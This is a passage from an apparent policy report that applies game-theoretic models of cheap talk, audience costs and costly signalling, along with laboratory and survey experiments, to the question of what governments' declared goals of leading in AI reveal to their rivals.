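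Real leaders do not reason through dozens of such rounds. Acharya and Ramsay ask readers to treat the rounds as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions about how rivals see them.

Unlike in Baliga and Sjöström's model, talk does not help these governments avoid arming. If a reassuring message could persuade some governments to hold back, one of them would have the lowest reading. A rival with a slightly lower reading is going to arm, but it would get 8 instead of 7 if that government held back, so it sends the reassuring message too. The listener cannot tell this rival from a sincere one, so the message fails to reassure.

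Acharya and Ramsay prove that talk is useless in their main examples if only one government can speak and it has a finite list of messages. They prove the same for two governments with two messages each, as long as a government gains only a little by cooperating with a cooperative rival instead of exploiting it. In the hunters' case that gain is 1 (9 instead of 8), just outside the range the proof covers. They leave open whether a richer exchange might work, so their results show only that talk often fails in this setting.

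The two models differ in what varies between governments. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, governments have different and unrelated costs of arming. Some care more about matching their rival than about catching it unarmed, which gives them a reason to send a different message from the others. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, governments differ only in how they read the same fact. None has an unusual reason to prefer coordination, so none will give up the chance to persuade its rival to hold back. Acharya and Ramsay add that the link between the two sides' information is not enough to explain why talk fails, because talk works in an earlier example by Baliga and Morris that also has such a link.

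Acharya and Ramsay compare the situation they model to the years before the First World War, when states were unsure how much the latest weapons favoured attack. The Second World War better fits models in which states are unsure of each other's aims, since the question then was what Germany wanted. Rivals in AI may face both kinds of doubt. A sincere statement of aims might ease a government's worry about what its rival wants, but it would do little to reassure a government that fears the technology favours whoever moves first. Better public evidence could ease that fear. Baliga and Sjöström point to research on similar models in which a sufficiently precise public signal makes cooperation possible again.

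### Words that provoke a response

In the autumn of 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality, and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. The exchange was private, so German voters could not hold the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, to his answer. The wording was also too vague to count as a bluff if Germany later did nothing. Yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria.

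Trager explains that Russia believed the message because a Germany that cared little about Austria would not have risked sending it. Both governments understood that even a hint of German hostility might drive Russia into an alliance with France, which Germany had defeated six years earlier. Bismarck warned in a circular at the time that a threat could push the tsar into harmful alliances.

In Fearon's model a state loses nothing when its rival believes it, so the model leaves out the risk that a threat will provoke the rival. In Trager's model a state that receives a threat can give in, refuse, or prepare for a conflict by arming, mobilising or finding allies. Once it has prepared, it may decide to fight. A state that cares little about the issue would rather stay quiet than provoke this.

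In one of his numerical examples, the listener begins with a 14% belief that the other state would fight over the issue. Of every 100 such states, 46 would make the threat, including all 14 that would fight. A threat raises the listener's estimate to about 31%, and silence lowers it to zero. The likelihood ratio of the threat is about 2.7. More than two thirds of the states that threaten are bluffing, but the listener still backs down 66% of the time after a threat and never does so without one.

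Costless threats can be informative only if the listener is neither too likely to give in nor too likely to resist. If the listener is very likely to give in, every state will threaten, so threats become uninformative. If it is very likely to resist, a determined state may prefer to attack without warning, before the listener has prepared. Trager suggests Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor as an example. Had Israel first demanded that Iraq stop building the reactor, Iraq would most likely have readied its air defences and kept building.

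The absence of a threat then does little to reassure the listener. In a version of the example in which the listener is more likely to resist, a threat raises its estimate from 14% to 49%, but such threats are rare, and the absence of one lowers the estimate only to 13%. Some of the states most willing to fight make no threat. Trager calls a war that results from this "diplomatically avoidable", because the listener would sometimes have backed down if it had known how determined the other side was.

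The same mechanism can work in public statements. Trager's example is President George W. Bush's description of Iran as part of an "axis of evil". Bush risked provoking Iran to obstruct American aims in Iraq, so his statement may have revealed something about how much he wanted Iranian policy to change. The inference is weaker if a leader expects to gain from the speech at home, because a leader who cared little about Iran might then take the same risk.

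### Reassurance and coercive bargaining

How a state is likely to mislead its rival depends on what it wants the rival to do. Yoder distinguishes reassurance from coercive bargaining. In reassurance, a state tries to convince a rival that their aims are compatible, so that the rival will not arm against it or try to hold it back. In coercive bargaining, a state tries to win concessions by convincing the rival that it cares enough to fight or accept heavy losses. A state that misleads will understate its aims when reassuring a rival and overstate them when bargaining.

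Yoder sets three conditions for reassurance. The rival must be unsure about the state's aims. Those aims must not conflict with the rival's so severely that the state would rather pursue them at once than reassure the rival. And the rival must be able to protect itself in ways that hurt the state, because otherwise the state gains nothing by reassuring it and does better to look tough.

Rising powers have the most reason to understate their aims. A rising state with hostile aims gains by cooperating while others can still hold it back and waiting until it is freer to act. But a rising state with friendly aims also cooperates, so a rival learns little from cooperation about what the state will do when it is strong. In Yoder's view, this is why American observers found it so hard to judge China in the early 2000s. China had shown little wish to overturn the international order, but it would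 have behaved in much the same way if it had wanted to overturn it.

In bargaining, a rising state's threat to fight is more believable because such a state has less reason to bluff. If it cares little about a dispute, it can back down and wait until it is in a stronger position. A rising state that does threaten to fight will also become more willing to do so as its power grows.

States can also mislead each other about which issue motivates them. China might want control of the South China Sea for its natural resources or for reasons of national identity, which would matter little to the United States. Or it might want to strengthen its military position or control trade routes, which would matter a great deal. A state seeking to reassure its rival will claim whichever motive worries that rival least, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it said it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans.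 In bargaining, a state has more reason to be honest about its priorities, because it wants concessions on the issues it values most.

The same two states can move from reassurance to bargaining. Yoder describes such a change in China's policy, from "hide capabilities and bide time" to "striving for achievement". China at first played down the urgency of its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea, but later stressed its willingness to fight for them. By then its rise had slowed and both sides had come to see their aims as incompatible, so there was less to gain from reassurance. If a state presses its claims more forcefully after such a change, its aims have not necessarily grown.

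### What a claim to AI leadership tells a rival

A claim to AI leadership does not clearly match either of Yoder's situations. Only one country can lead, so the aims conflict, as they do in bargaining. But bargaining also requires something the rival can concede, and no government can hand over world leadership in a technology. A government can, however, concede things that would help, such as access to chips or influence over technical standards. A declaration that comes with demands for such concessions is a bargaining move, so a rival should expect some exaggeration.

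Without such demands, the situation is closer to reassurance. A bold claim is then stronger evidence of commitment, as in Crawford and Sobel's model when the speaker has reason to sound modest. This applies most to a rising power. Yoder argues that a state past the peak of its power has probably already shown what it wants through its behavior when it faced few constraints, so its statements reveal less about its intent.

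The models predict different inferences from the same sentence, "We will lead the world in AI":

| Model | When it applies | What the listener should infer |
|---|---|---|
| Fearon | The speaker wants concessions and loses nothing if the listener believes it | Nothing that should change the listener's behaviour |
| Baliga and Sjöström | Each side doubts the other's aims, and leading alone brings little advantage | If the sentence counts as "hawk", the speaker is fairly tough and would hold back if it were sure that its rival would |
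| Acharya and Ramsay | Both sides doubt whether the technology rewards the first mover | Probably nothing that would make restraint safe |
| Trager | Being believed would provoke costly countermeasures | The speaker is more determined than the listener had thought |
| Yoder, reassurance | The speaker wants to avoid opposition | The aim is probably real, since the speaker had reason to hide it |
| Yoder, bargaining | The speaker wants concessions | The aim may be smaller than the speaker claims |

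The condition listed for Baliga and Sjöström's model may be the hardest to meet. Their equilibrium would be possible if being alone in the lead brought only a modest commercial advantage. But if it brought a decisive military one, each government would do better to build regardless of what the other did, and talk could not stop them. How much a listener can learn from a declared AI goal therefore depends partly on how large an advantage both governments believe a lead in AI would bring.

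Trager's model also requires that the speaker expected countermeasures when it spoke. If a government announced its plan before any rival had thought of restricting its access to chips, it was not knowingly accepting that risk, so the announcement is weaker evidence of determination than the same words would be after the restrictions began. An analyst can look for signs of what officials expected, such as internal debates about how foreigners would react.

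In both Trager's model and Baliga and Sjöström's, a listener can learn something about a state from its bold claims, but the models differ on whether that state would hold back. Trager's determined state may fight if its rival resists, whereas Baliga and Sjöström's self-declared hawk holds back once it knows that its rival is also a hawk. Two governments that both claim the lead and keep building are not in Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium. A rival would learn more about which kind of government it faced by offering a limit that it could verify and watching the response than by hearing the claim again.

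## Statements heard by several audiences, and pledges that carry a cost

When a government announces that it will lead the world in AI, its ministries, local officials, companies, investors, voters, allies and rivals all hear the same statement. They may respond differently, and the government cares about each response. A rival could safely ignore some claims if it were the only listener, but it may have reason to believe them because investors or officials are listening too.

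### One speaker and two listeners

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, modelled the simplest case. A speaker knows which of two situations is real, but two listeners don't. Each listener chooses between two actions, one suited to each situation. The speaker's payoff is the sum of what it gets from the two listeners' choices.

A speaker talking privately to one listener can be believed only if it would never gain by misleading that listener. When two listeners hear the same public message, its credibility depends on the speaker's total gain from misleading them both, so a strong reason to be honest with one can outweigh a weak temptation to deceive the other.

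One example in Farrell and Gibbons is a firm that deals with a credit rating agency and a trade union. The firm always wants the agency to think it is doing well and the union to think it is doing badly, so neither has reason to believe what the firm tells it in private. In public, a false claim that helped the firm with one would hurt it with the other, so the firm may do best to tell the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

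A second audience can also make a speaker less honest, an effect called subversion. For example, someone writing a reference may be less frank if the candidate will read it. If heads of state had to negotiate entirely in public, they might offer only "vacuous posturing".

In this model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private would also be honest with both in public. This rule can fail when there are more situations to distinguish. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) found cases with three types of speaker in which the speaker can convey information in private but no public statement is credible.

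### A slogan for investors that a rival overhears

Suppose a government that is either serious or half-hearted about AI uses the slogan "we will lead the world" to attract investment. If investors believe it, they put money into the country's AI firms. This is worth 10 to a serious government and 3 to a half-hearted one, which has less use for the industry. If a rival believes the slogan, it restricts chip exports, and either type of government loses 5.

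Both kinds of government would claim to be serious if they spoke only to investors, and half-hearted if they spoke only to the rival, so neither listener would learn anything. In public, a serious government gains 10 − 5 = 5 if its listeners believe the slogan, while a half-hearted one loses 2. Both listeners can therefore believe the slogan, because only a serious government uses it.

The result depends on how much the restrictions would hurt:

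| Cost of the rival's restrictions | Serious government's gain if believed | Half-hearted government's gain if believed | What the rival learns from the slogan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | Nothing, because both would use it |
| 5 | 5 | −2 | The government is serious |
| 12 | −2 | −9 | Nothing, because neither would want to be believed |

The slogan is informative only if the restrictions cost between 3 and 10. Below 3, a government can boast whether or not it is serious, and above 10, even a serious government keeps quiet in public. It might still brief investors privately, so public modesty is not good evidence that a government lacks ambition.

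Officials at home can make the slogan more informative. For example, local officials in China take national plans as guidance on what to build. If they respond to the slogan with projects that lower a half-hearted government's payoff by 4, that government loses by using the slogan even when the restrictions lower its payoff by only 2, because 3 − 2 − 4 = −3. Voters can have the opposite effect. If their reward for any government that promises to lead is worth 4, a half-hearted government gains 3 − 5 + 4 = 2 when the restrictions lower its payoff by 5. Both kinds of government then use the slogan, and the rival learns nothing from it. A rival should therefore give more weight to a plan that officials will carry out than to the same words in a campaign speech.

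Some speakers do best by staying vague. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who has one promotion to offer and wants both candidates to stay with the firm. Each will stay for an even chance of promotion but leave if she learns the other will get it, so the boss reveals nothing. A government is in the same position if investors are already willing to fund its AI firms and the rival has no plans to restrict its supply of chips. If it made its intent clear, a serious government would lose the chips and a half-hearted one would lose the investment.

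### Extremists who stir up an arms race

Senators, generals and company executives also talk in public about a rival's AI goals, and some want their own government to be more aggressive. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström studied the effect of such people by adding a third party, an "extremist", to their earlier arms race model.

The extremist lives in country A and knows how reluctant A's government is to arm, but country B's government does not know this. A hawkish extremist wants A to arm and B to stay unarmed. Both governments know what the extremist wants, and the extremist can only make public statements.

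For an example with invented numbers, let a government gain 0.1 by being the only one armed and lose 0.8 by being the only one unarmed. Each government's private cost of arming is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without the extremist, each arms if its cost is below 0.33. With the extremist, the outcome is:

| A's cost of arming | Share of cases | The extremist | Country A | Chance that B arms |
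|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | 45% | Stays silent | Arms | 50% |
| 0.45 to 0.66 | 21% | Provokes | Arms | 80% |
| Above 0.66 | 34% | Stays silent | Does not arm | 50% |

A provocation works because it reveals that A's own government is wavering and could be frightened into arming. The extremist speaks out only in that case, so B expects A to arm and arms too unless its own cost of arming is above 0.8. A then arms because it expects B to. In the other cases, a provocation would not change what A did and would only make B more likely to arm, so the extremist stays silent.

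Silence also makes matters worse, because B learns from it that A's government is not one of the waverers, all of whom would have stayed unarmed without an extremist. B therefore arms 50% of the time after silence, compared with 33% when there is no extremist. Overall, the extremist raises the chance that both countries arm from 11% to 39% and lowers the chance that neither does from 44% to 17%.

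The two governments could in principle ignore the extremist, since a babbling equilibrium exists here too. Baliga and Sjöström show that this may become impossible if a leader who doesn't respond to a provocation looks weak. They mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because of his handling of the Iranian hostage crisis. If hitting back is popular enough, provocations work in the only equilibrium.

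All this assumes that each country is more inclined to arm when it expects the other to. If each would instead back down when the other armed, a hawkish extremist would have no influence. A pacifist could then persuade A to back down, but only by making B more aggressive.

For AI, the model suggests that quoting a rival's goals can tell the rival something about the speaker. Suppose an American senator cites China's 2030 goal in a speech calling for a crash programme. Beijing may infer that the senator thinks the White House is wavering and could be pushed into a race, and may start to prepare for one.

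That inference is reasonable only if the senator would have kept quiet when a provocation was pointless or harmful. A chip maker that profits whenever either country builds has no reason to hold back. It would quote the rival at every opportunity, so under the model both governments should ignore it.

### Leaders who provoke a rival to win support at home

A leader may also provoke a rival deliberately. *Collusion Among Adversaries* (Malis 2025) models a leader who wants a third party, such as voters, a legislature or an ally, to support a conflict. The third party will do so only if it thinks the conflict is coming anyway. The leader sends the rival a hostile cheap-talk message. A moderately hostile rival can't tell whether the leader is bluffing, so it prepares for conflict. The third party sees the preparations and supports the leader.

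Malis calls the exchange collusion because both leaders gain from it. One gets political support, and the other gets a warning in time to prepare. Malis's main example is the Ems Dispatch of 1870, which provoked France into starting a war. Bismarck wanted the smaller German states to unite under Prussia and needed them to see France as a threat. In Malis's account, South Korea's government tried and failed to provoke North Korea in 2024 with drone flights that dropped propaganda leaflets, and the South Korean public rejected President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law.

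The leader does not need to hide the provocation from voters. In an earlier version by Malis, voters decide whether to keep their leader in office, and they care about the danger ahead rather than who started the quarrel. So they can watch their leader provoke the rival and still reasonably conclude from the rival's reaction that they need a tough leader.

However, the reaction is weaker evidence of hostility than it would have been without the provocation. Suppose that of 100 possible rivals, 20 are hostile, 30 are moderate and 50 are harmless. Without a provocation, only the 20 hostile rivals prepare for conflict, so any rival that prepares is hostile. After a provocation, the 30 moderate rivals prepare too, so only 20 of the 50 that prepare, or 40%, are hostile.

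A president who wanted Congress to fund a larger AI programme could use this mechanism by promising American dominance, waiting for China to expand its own programme, and citing the expansion as proof of a threat. Members of Congress should then ask whether China would have expanded without that promise. The same question applies to a company that quotes a new Chinese target when it asks for subsidies or lighter rules.

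Malis's model also implies that if hostile messages can provoke a rival, friendly ones can reassure it, because the rival knows that a leader who wanted a conflict would have sent a hostile one. When all degrees of hostility are equally likely, peace is more common with these messages than without them.

### When voters punish a broken pledge

A pledge stops being cheap talk when breaking it carries a penalty. It becomes informative if that penalty would deter a government from making a pledge it did not mean. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon argued that a leader's own public can impose such a penalty. In his model, two states in a crisis can each attack, back down or continue to escalate in public. The longer a leader escalates, the more the public will punish a retreat, a penalty Fearon called an audience cost. He concluded that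 the side facing higher audience costs is less likely to back down, and that democracies may therefore find it easier to make credible threats.

Historians and political scientists have since questioned how often this happens. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) found that leaders usually avoid threats clear enough to trap them, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches earlier words. *Audience Costs* (Trachtenberg, 2012) examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs decided them. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) cites both works and describes the evidence on costly signals as mixed.

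Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs should be hard to observe if they work. A leader who expects severe punishment will avoid making empty threats, so historians will rarely find a leader who was punished for one. This is a fair reason not to judge the theory by counting punishments, but it also makes the theory harder to test. Jessica Weeks, in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), argued that senior officials in many autocracies can remove a leader who backs down. The theory might then apply to a Chinese leader as well as an American one, provided foreigners can see that this punishment is possible.

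A goal such as leading the world in AI fits the theory less well than a threat does. In a crisis, everyone can usually see whether a leader has backed down. A government that promised to lead in AI can point to patents, users, models or factories, whichever looks best when the deadline comes. Suppose making the promise is worth 5 to a government, and voters would impose a penalty of 10 for missing the goal. A serious government misses it 40% of the time and a half-hearted one 90% of the time, so their expected penalties are 4 and 9. Only the serious government promises, because only its expected penalty is below 5. If voters have just a one in five chance of recognising a failure, the expected penalties fall to 0.8 and 1.8. Both governments then make the promise, so observers can't use it to tell them apart.

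Audience costs might matter more if a government later wanted to compromise. A president who had promised AI dominance and then signed a treaty limiting the most powerful systems would risk being accused of surrendering. A promise of dominance may therefore be better evidence that a government will resist limits than that it will achieve dominance.

Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise of restraint to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained from doing so. Other countries could normally retaliate in later dealings, but a state with a decisive AI advantage might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think a government would still have some reason to keep its promise, since it might prefer prosperity and a good reputation to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this alone would make the promise credible.

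### A reputation for honesty

Anne Sartori has proposed a reason for states to be honest that does not depend on voters. In *The Might of the Pen* (2002) and *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), she points out that states face each other in repeated disputes, and that a state caught bluffing is less likely to be believed for some time. A state may therefore admit that it won't fight over a minor issue so that others will believe it about a major one. Its statements can then be informative even if they are private and carry no direct penalty.

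Sartori's best-known case is China's warning in 1950 that it would enter the Korean War if American troops advanced into North Korea. She argues that American officials dismissed the warning partly because China had threatened to invade Taiwan but had not done so. The warning was sincere, and China entered the war.

This kind of reputation can discipline a speaker only if others can tell a false statement from a true one. If a country fails to lead in AI by 2030, its rivals still cannot tell whether it lied about its aims or tried and fell short. A specific promise gives them more to check. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage gives the example of a military that says it will not use AI in nuclear command and control. Without evidence, outsiders have good reason to doubt this promise, but if they ever found such a system, they would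 know the military had broken it.

### Four ways to pay for a pledge

Fearon's later work distinguished two kinds of costly signal, sunk costs and tied hands. Quek adds two more by asking when a government bears the cost and whether its later conduct changes the amount. CSET's 2023 report *Decoding Intentions* applied all four to AI, and the examples in the last column come from it.

| Kind of signal | When the government pays | Effect of its later conduct | AI examples |
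|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms, large testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools to account for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | It recovers part of the cost if it keeps its word | More interpretable models, work on AI investment standards, alternative design principles |

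Real signals often combine several kinds of cost. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base abroad, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an instalment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost for a country that threatens war, because they are expensive to build but reduce its losses if it carries out the threat.

Some instalments are easier to stop than others. When a government announces ten years of AI funding, most of the money is only promised, and a successor may be able to cancel it. Quek notes that such a signal may need support from tied hands, such as a law that would be embarrassing or difficult to repeal.

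Several of the signals that CSET's researchers discussed in 2023 have not lasted. CSET's *Costly signaling* (December 2023) emphasised the value of clear signals when discussing President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The following month, the United States declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. A president can abandon a predecessor's policy statement with little political damage, so such statements did not bind the United States very tightly.

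*Decoding Intentions* praised the AI company Anthropic for delaying the release of its chatbot Claude until another company had a comparable product, and classed the lost business as an instalment cost. Anthropic has since released one model after another in direct competition with OpenAI and Google. The delay may have been a sincere signal at the time, but it was a poor predictor of how quickly the company would release models once competition was under way.

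Interest in accounting for chips has grown since 2023, though for a different purpose. According to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, the proposed Chip Security Act aims to prevent smuggling by requiring advanced American chips to carry a mechanism that verifies their location. Reassuring China would require a different measure, such as letting Chinese inspectors confirm how many chips American data centres were using.

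A government can also send a costly signal without intending to. American statements about "democratic AI" tie the technology to human rights and privacy. CSET warns that these statements could alienate partners that do not share those principles and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

Costly reassurance can prolong a conflict. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* models two groups that deal with each other over several generations and remember their last encounter imperfectly. Costly messages help them avoid unnecessary wars, but can also entrench a stalemate once fighting has begun. If the messages have a small chance of leaking, a public record of failed reconciliation makes conflicts last longer.

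Which of the four kinds could work for AI depends on what a government wants to prove. A large sunk cost can help show that a government is serious about leading, if a half-hearted one would not think the lead worth the money. It works poorly for showing restraint because, as Patell and Guest point out, a government waiting to use an AI advantage against its rivals would be at least as willing to pay as a restrained one. Instalment costs have the same weakness, because the government pays them whether or not it keeps its promise.

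They see more potential in reducible costs, such as assets that the United States would place in escrow and lose if it broke its promise. A $100 billion deposit would deter a government that expected to gain less than that from breaking its word. If the gain were lasting military dominance, a rival might doubt that any deposit was large enough.

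## Laboratory and survey experiments on costless and costly messages

Game theorists generally assume that speakers lie whenever they benefit from it and that listeners allow for this. Experimenters can check both assumptions because they set the payoffs and therefore know whether a message is true, which no analyst can know about a government's declared aims.

### Speakers who are more honest than theory predicts

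In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) turned Crawford and Sobel's model into a laboratory game. One participant saw a number and sent a message about it to another, who then chose an action. As in the model, the two wanted somewhat different actions, so the sender had a reason to mislead.

Senders' messages revealed more about the number than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than they should have. This extra honesty and trust made little difference to payoffs, which on average were close to what the theory predicts for both sides. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among Taiwanese participants, who played one version with five possible numbers and a simpler one with three.

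A common explanation is that people think only a few steps ahead. In theory, speakers keep raising their claims as listeners learn to discount them, until precise claims mean nothing. If people stop after a step or two, a speaker whose true commitment is 0.5 still makes a higher claim than one at 0.2, so a listener who discounts every claim slightly can learn a good deal.

Experiments also support the model's prediction that messages reveal less as the two sides' interests diverge. Senders' extra honesty is therefore least useful for judging a government's stated goal of leading the world in AI, which only one government can achieve. Receivers' extra trust could do harm, because an official as trusting as Cai and Wang's receivers might respond to a boast as if it were a plan.

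### Costless threats

In most earlier experiments where interests conflicted sharply, talk had little effect. In a 2004 study by Sundali and Seale, for example, participants exaggerated their intention to enter a market and the others ignored them. *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) reviews this work and reports a new experiment with a different result.

In the game, a defender faces eight challengers one after another. Each challenger decides whether to enter, and the defender decides whether to fight. One defender in three is strong and prefers to fight. The others are weak, and earn 160 points for giving way to a challenger but 70 for fighting. Challengers cannot tell which kind they face, but they can see how the defender treated earlier challengers.

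The participants were undergraduates, and the main tests used the choices of 16 challengers and 16 defenders. They first played the game five times without messages. Then defenders had to tell each challenger privately whether they would fight. Later challengers never saw the message, so a defender who broke their word faced no penalty. In theory, every defender should threaten to fight and every challenger should ignore the threat.

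Defenders did threaten, in 91% of cases. A threat was therefore very weak evidence of strength. Even if every strong defender made one, hearing it should have raised a challenger's belief that the defender was strong only from 33% to about 37%. Challengers reacted far more than that:

| Challenger's situation | Entered without messages | Entered after a threat |
|---|---|---|
| First challenger | 83% | 38% |
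| Second challenger, after the first stayed out | 100% | 52% |
| Second challenger, after the defender fought the first | 26% | 12% |
| Any later challenger, after the defender had given way | 95% | 85% |

The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Threats from defenders who had not yet given way stopped deterring entry after the second challenger, and by the later encounters they made it slightly more likely.

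Threats also seemed to affect the people who made them. In the first encounter, weak defenders fought 16 percentage points more often when they could send messages, although this result is borderline because there were so few participants. Among defenders who had already given way once, 17% fought when they could send messages, compared with fewer than 3% when they could not.

Tingley and Walter think that threats worked because some participants understood the game better than others. Even a weak defender should fight early on to scare off later challengers, and a threat may have shown that the defender understood this. Defenders may also have disliked lying or wanted to be consistent. Practice is another possible cause, since everyone played the silent version first. Challengers' behaviour changed little over its five repetitions. Defenders' behaviour changed between the first and second,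 so Tingley and Walter excluded the first when comparing how often weak defenders fought.

If the first explanation is right, the threats revealed competence more than resolve. In theory, early challengers should stay out even when nobody can speak, but 83% of the first challengers entered, so the threats brought play closer to what theory predicts. Experienced diplomats might learn less from such threats. The wish to be consistent could matter more for AI, because a leader who has publicly promised dominance may become keener to pursue it. The promise would then partly create the aim that a rival thought it revealed.

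### Messages before an arms race

Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model on 160 participants at the University of Birmingham. Each played once, with an anonymous partner, and earned about £7 on average. They chose between "X" and "Y", neutral labels for building weapons and not building them. If only one player built, that player gained 5 points and the other lost 11.

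Participants differed in what building cost them:

- One in ten had a cost of 3 and did best to build whatever the partner did.
- Four in ten had a cost of 5.1 and did best to build if they saw even a 2% chance that the partner would.
- Half had a high cost, which was 9 in some sessions and 8 in others.

In Baliga and Sjöström's theory, fear should spread to everyone when the high cost is 8, but players with a high cost of 9 can hold back. Khan tested both costs with and without messages, using 40 participants for each combination.

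| High cost | Built, without messages | Built, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| 8 | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

The difference between 22 and 26 could easily be due to chance, so the experiment gives no clear sign of the predicted spiral. Khan suggests that participants did not reason through enough steps about each other's beliefs. The payoffs also gave them little reason to, since a participant with a cost of 8 who expected exactly those with lower costs to build would earn the same on average from building as from holding back.

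Messages had a much larger effect. When participants could write whatever they liked before choosing, building fell from 48 of 80 to 6 of 80. That is close to the number of participants with a cost of 3, whom no message should have dissuaded from building. The result supports the claim that talk can prevent an arms race. It does not show that talk works as Baliga and Sjöström proposed, with fairly tough players calling themselves hawks, because participants were not limited to the messages "hawk" and "dove".

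The small stakes may explain part of the effect. With so few others building, a participant with a cost of 5.1 could expect to gain less than 20 pence by building. Most of these participants must have given it up. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from building would give up far more by not building.

Khan also tested the later model in which an extremist provokes two countries into arming. A third party recommended a choice to the players. In some versions, more of them then chose the aggressive option, but none of the increases was statistically significant. Players may have ignored the recommendation or seen the peaceful option as safer or fairer. These experiments give little support to the idea that a hawkish senator could lead two undecided governments into a race.

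### When cooperation carries a risk

The political scientist Andrew Kydd has argued that peaceful states can always reassure each other, however distrustful they are, by first cooperating on an issue of middling importance. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this with 321 participants at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. The experimenters made some players benign and others hostile, and told each player only the odds that the partner was benign. Each pair then chose twice whether to cooperate, without being able to talk. In the second round the payoffs were:

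| Outcome | Benign player earns | Hostile player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Only the partner cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Neither cooperates | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Only the player cooperates | $0 | $0 |

The first round had the same payoffs multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2. Suppose that number is 1, and each player believes there is a one in three chance that the partner is benign. If benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile ones do not, a benign player loses 11 cents on average by cooperating but gains 22 cents in the second round, because a benign partner now trusts that player. A hostile player would lose 33 cents for the same gain, so hostile players do not cooperate, and first-round cooperation proves that a player is benign.

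If the first round were worth a fifth as much, the hostile player would give up only 7 cents and would pretend to be benign. If it were worth twice as much, the benign player would give up 22 cents, which is the most it could gain.

The results were in the direction Kydd predicted. Benign players made up less than 60% of first-round cooperators at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Since about half of all players were benign, the likelihood ratio of cooperation rose from below 1.5 to about 5.5. Players' stated beliefs about their partners also changed more when the stakes were higher.

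But players cooperated much less than the model predicts. Two benign players should always have cooperated in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and initial trust. Their actual cooperation rate peaked at 54%, when trust was high and the first round was worth as much as the second. When trust was low, between 60% and 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at middling stakes.

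Some benign players lost money by being too pessimistic. In one high-trust condition, benign players who cooperated in the first round earned 91 cents on average over the game, while those who refused earned 65 cents. Across all the conditions where cooperating in the first round would have earned benign players more, they refused 43% of the time. Those who refused identified their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

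Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of rational states but may describe how some people think. Mearsheimer and Rosato attribute distrust to the lack of any authority above states, but the players in the experiment all faced the same rules and only some assumed the worst. How a government judges a rival's intentions may therefore depend partly on who is in office.

### Reassurance is harder to believe than hostility

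In Tingley and Walter's experiment, challengers often backed down after a costless threat, while in Yoder and Haynes's, many players distrusted partners who had taken a real risk to cooperate. The games are too different to compare directly, but *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found a similar imbalance. Its respondents saw the mobilisation of even a small part of another country's army as a credible sign of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of a large part as conciliatory.

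People also differ in how much they learn from the same costly signal. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) used survey experiments to study how existing beliefs affect how people interpret such signals. The respondents most likely to become more trusting were those who had needed reassurance least, so costly signals pushed opinions further apart.

As a hypothetical example, suppose one person thinks there is a 60% chance that a rival is peaceful and another thinks there is a 20% chance. If both gave a concession a likelihood ratio of 3, their estimates would rise to 82% and 43%. But if the second person suspected a trick and gave it a ratio of 1.1, the second estimate would rise to only 22%, and the gap between them would grow from 40 percentage points to 60.

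Such a listener is hard to reassure, because how costly a signal seems depends partly on who is judging it. An American offer to limit AI development might persuade Chinese officials who already favoured cooperation but not their more suspicious colleagues. Those colleagues would also resist a costless promise, which would give them less evidence of American intent.

### Experiments on AI statements

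No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown the public or officials a rival's statement about AI and measured how their beliefs changed. The nearest work is a survey experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report, in which Americans read short messages about an AI arms race with China. Most of the messages barely changed their preferences, but one about the risks of a race led to a 27% reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. These messages were arguments about American policy, so they do not show how Americans would read a pledge from Beijing.

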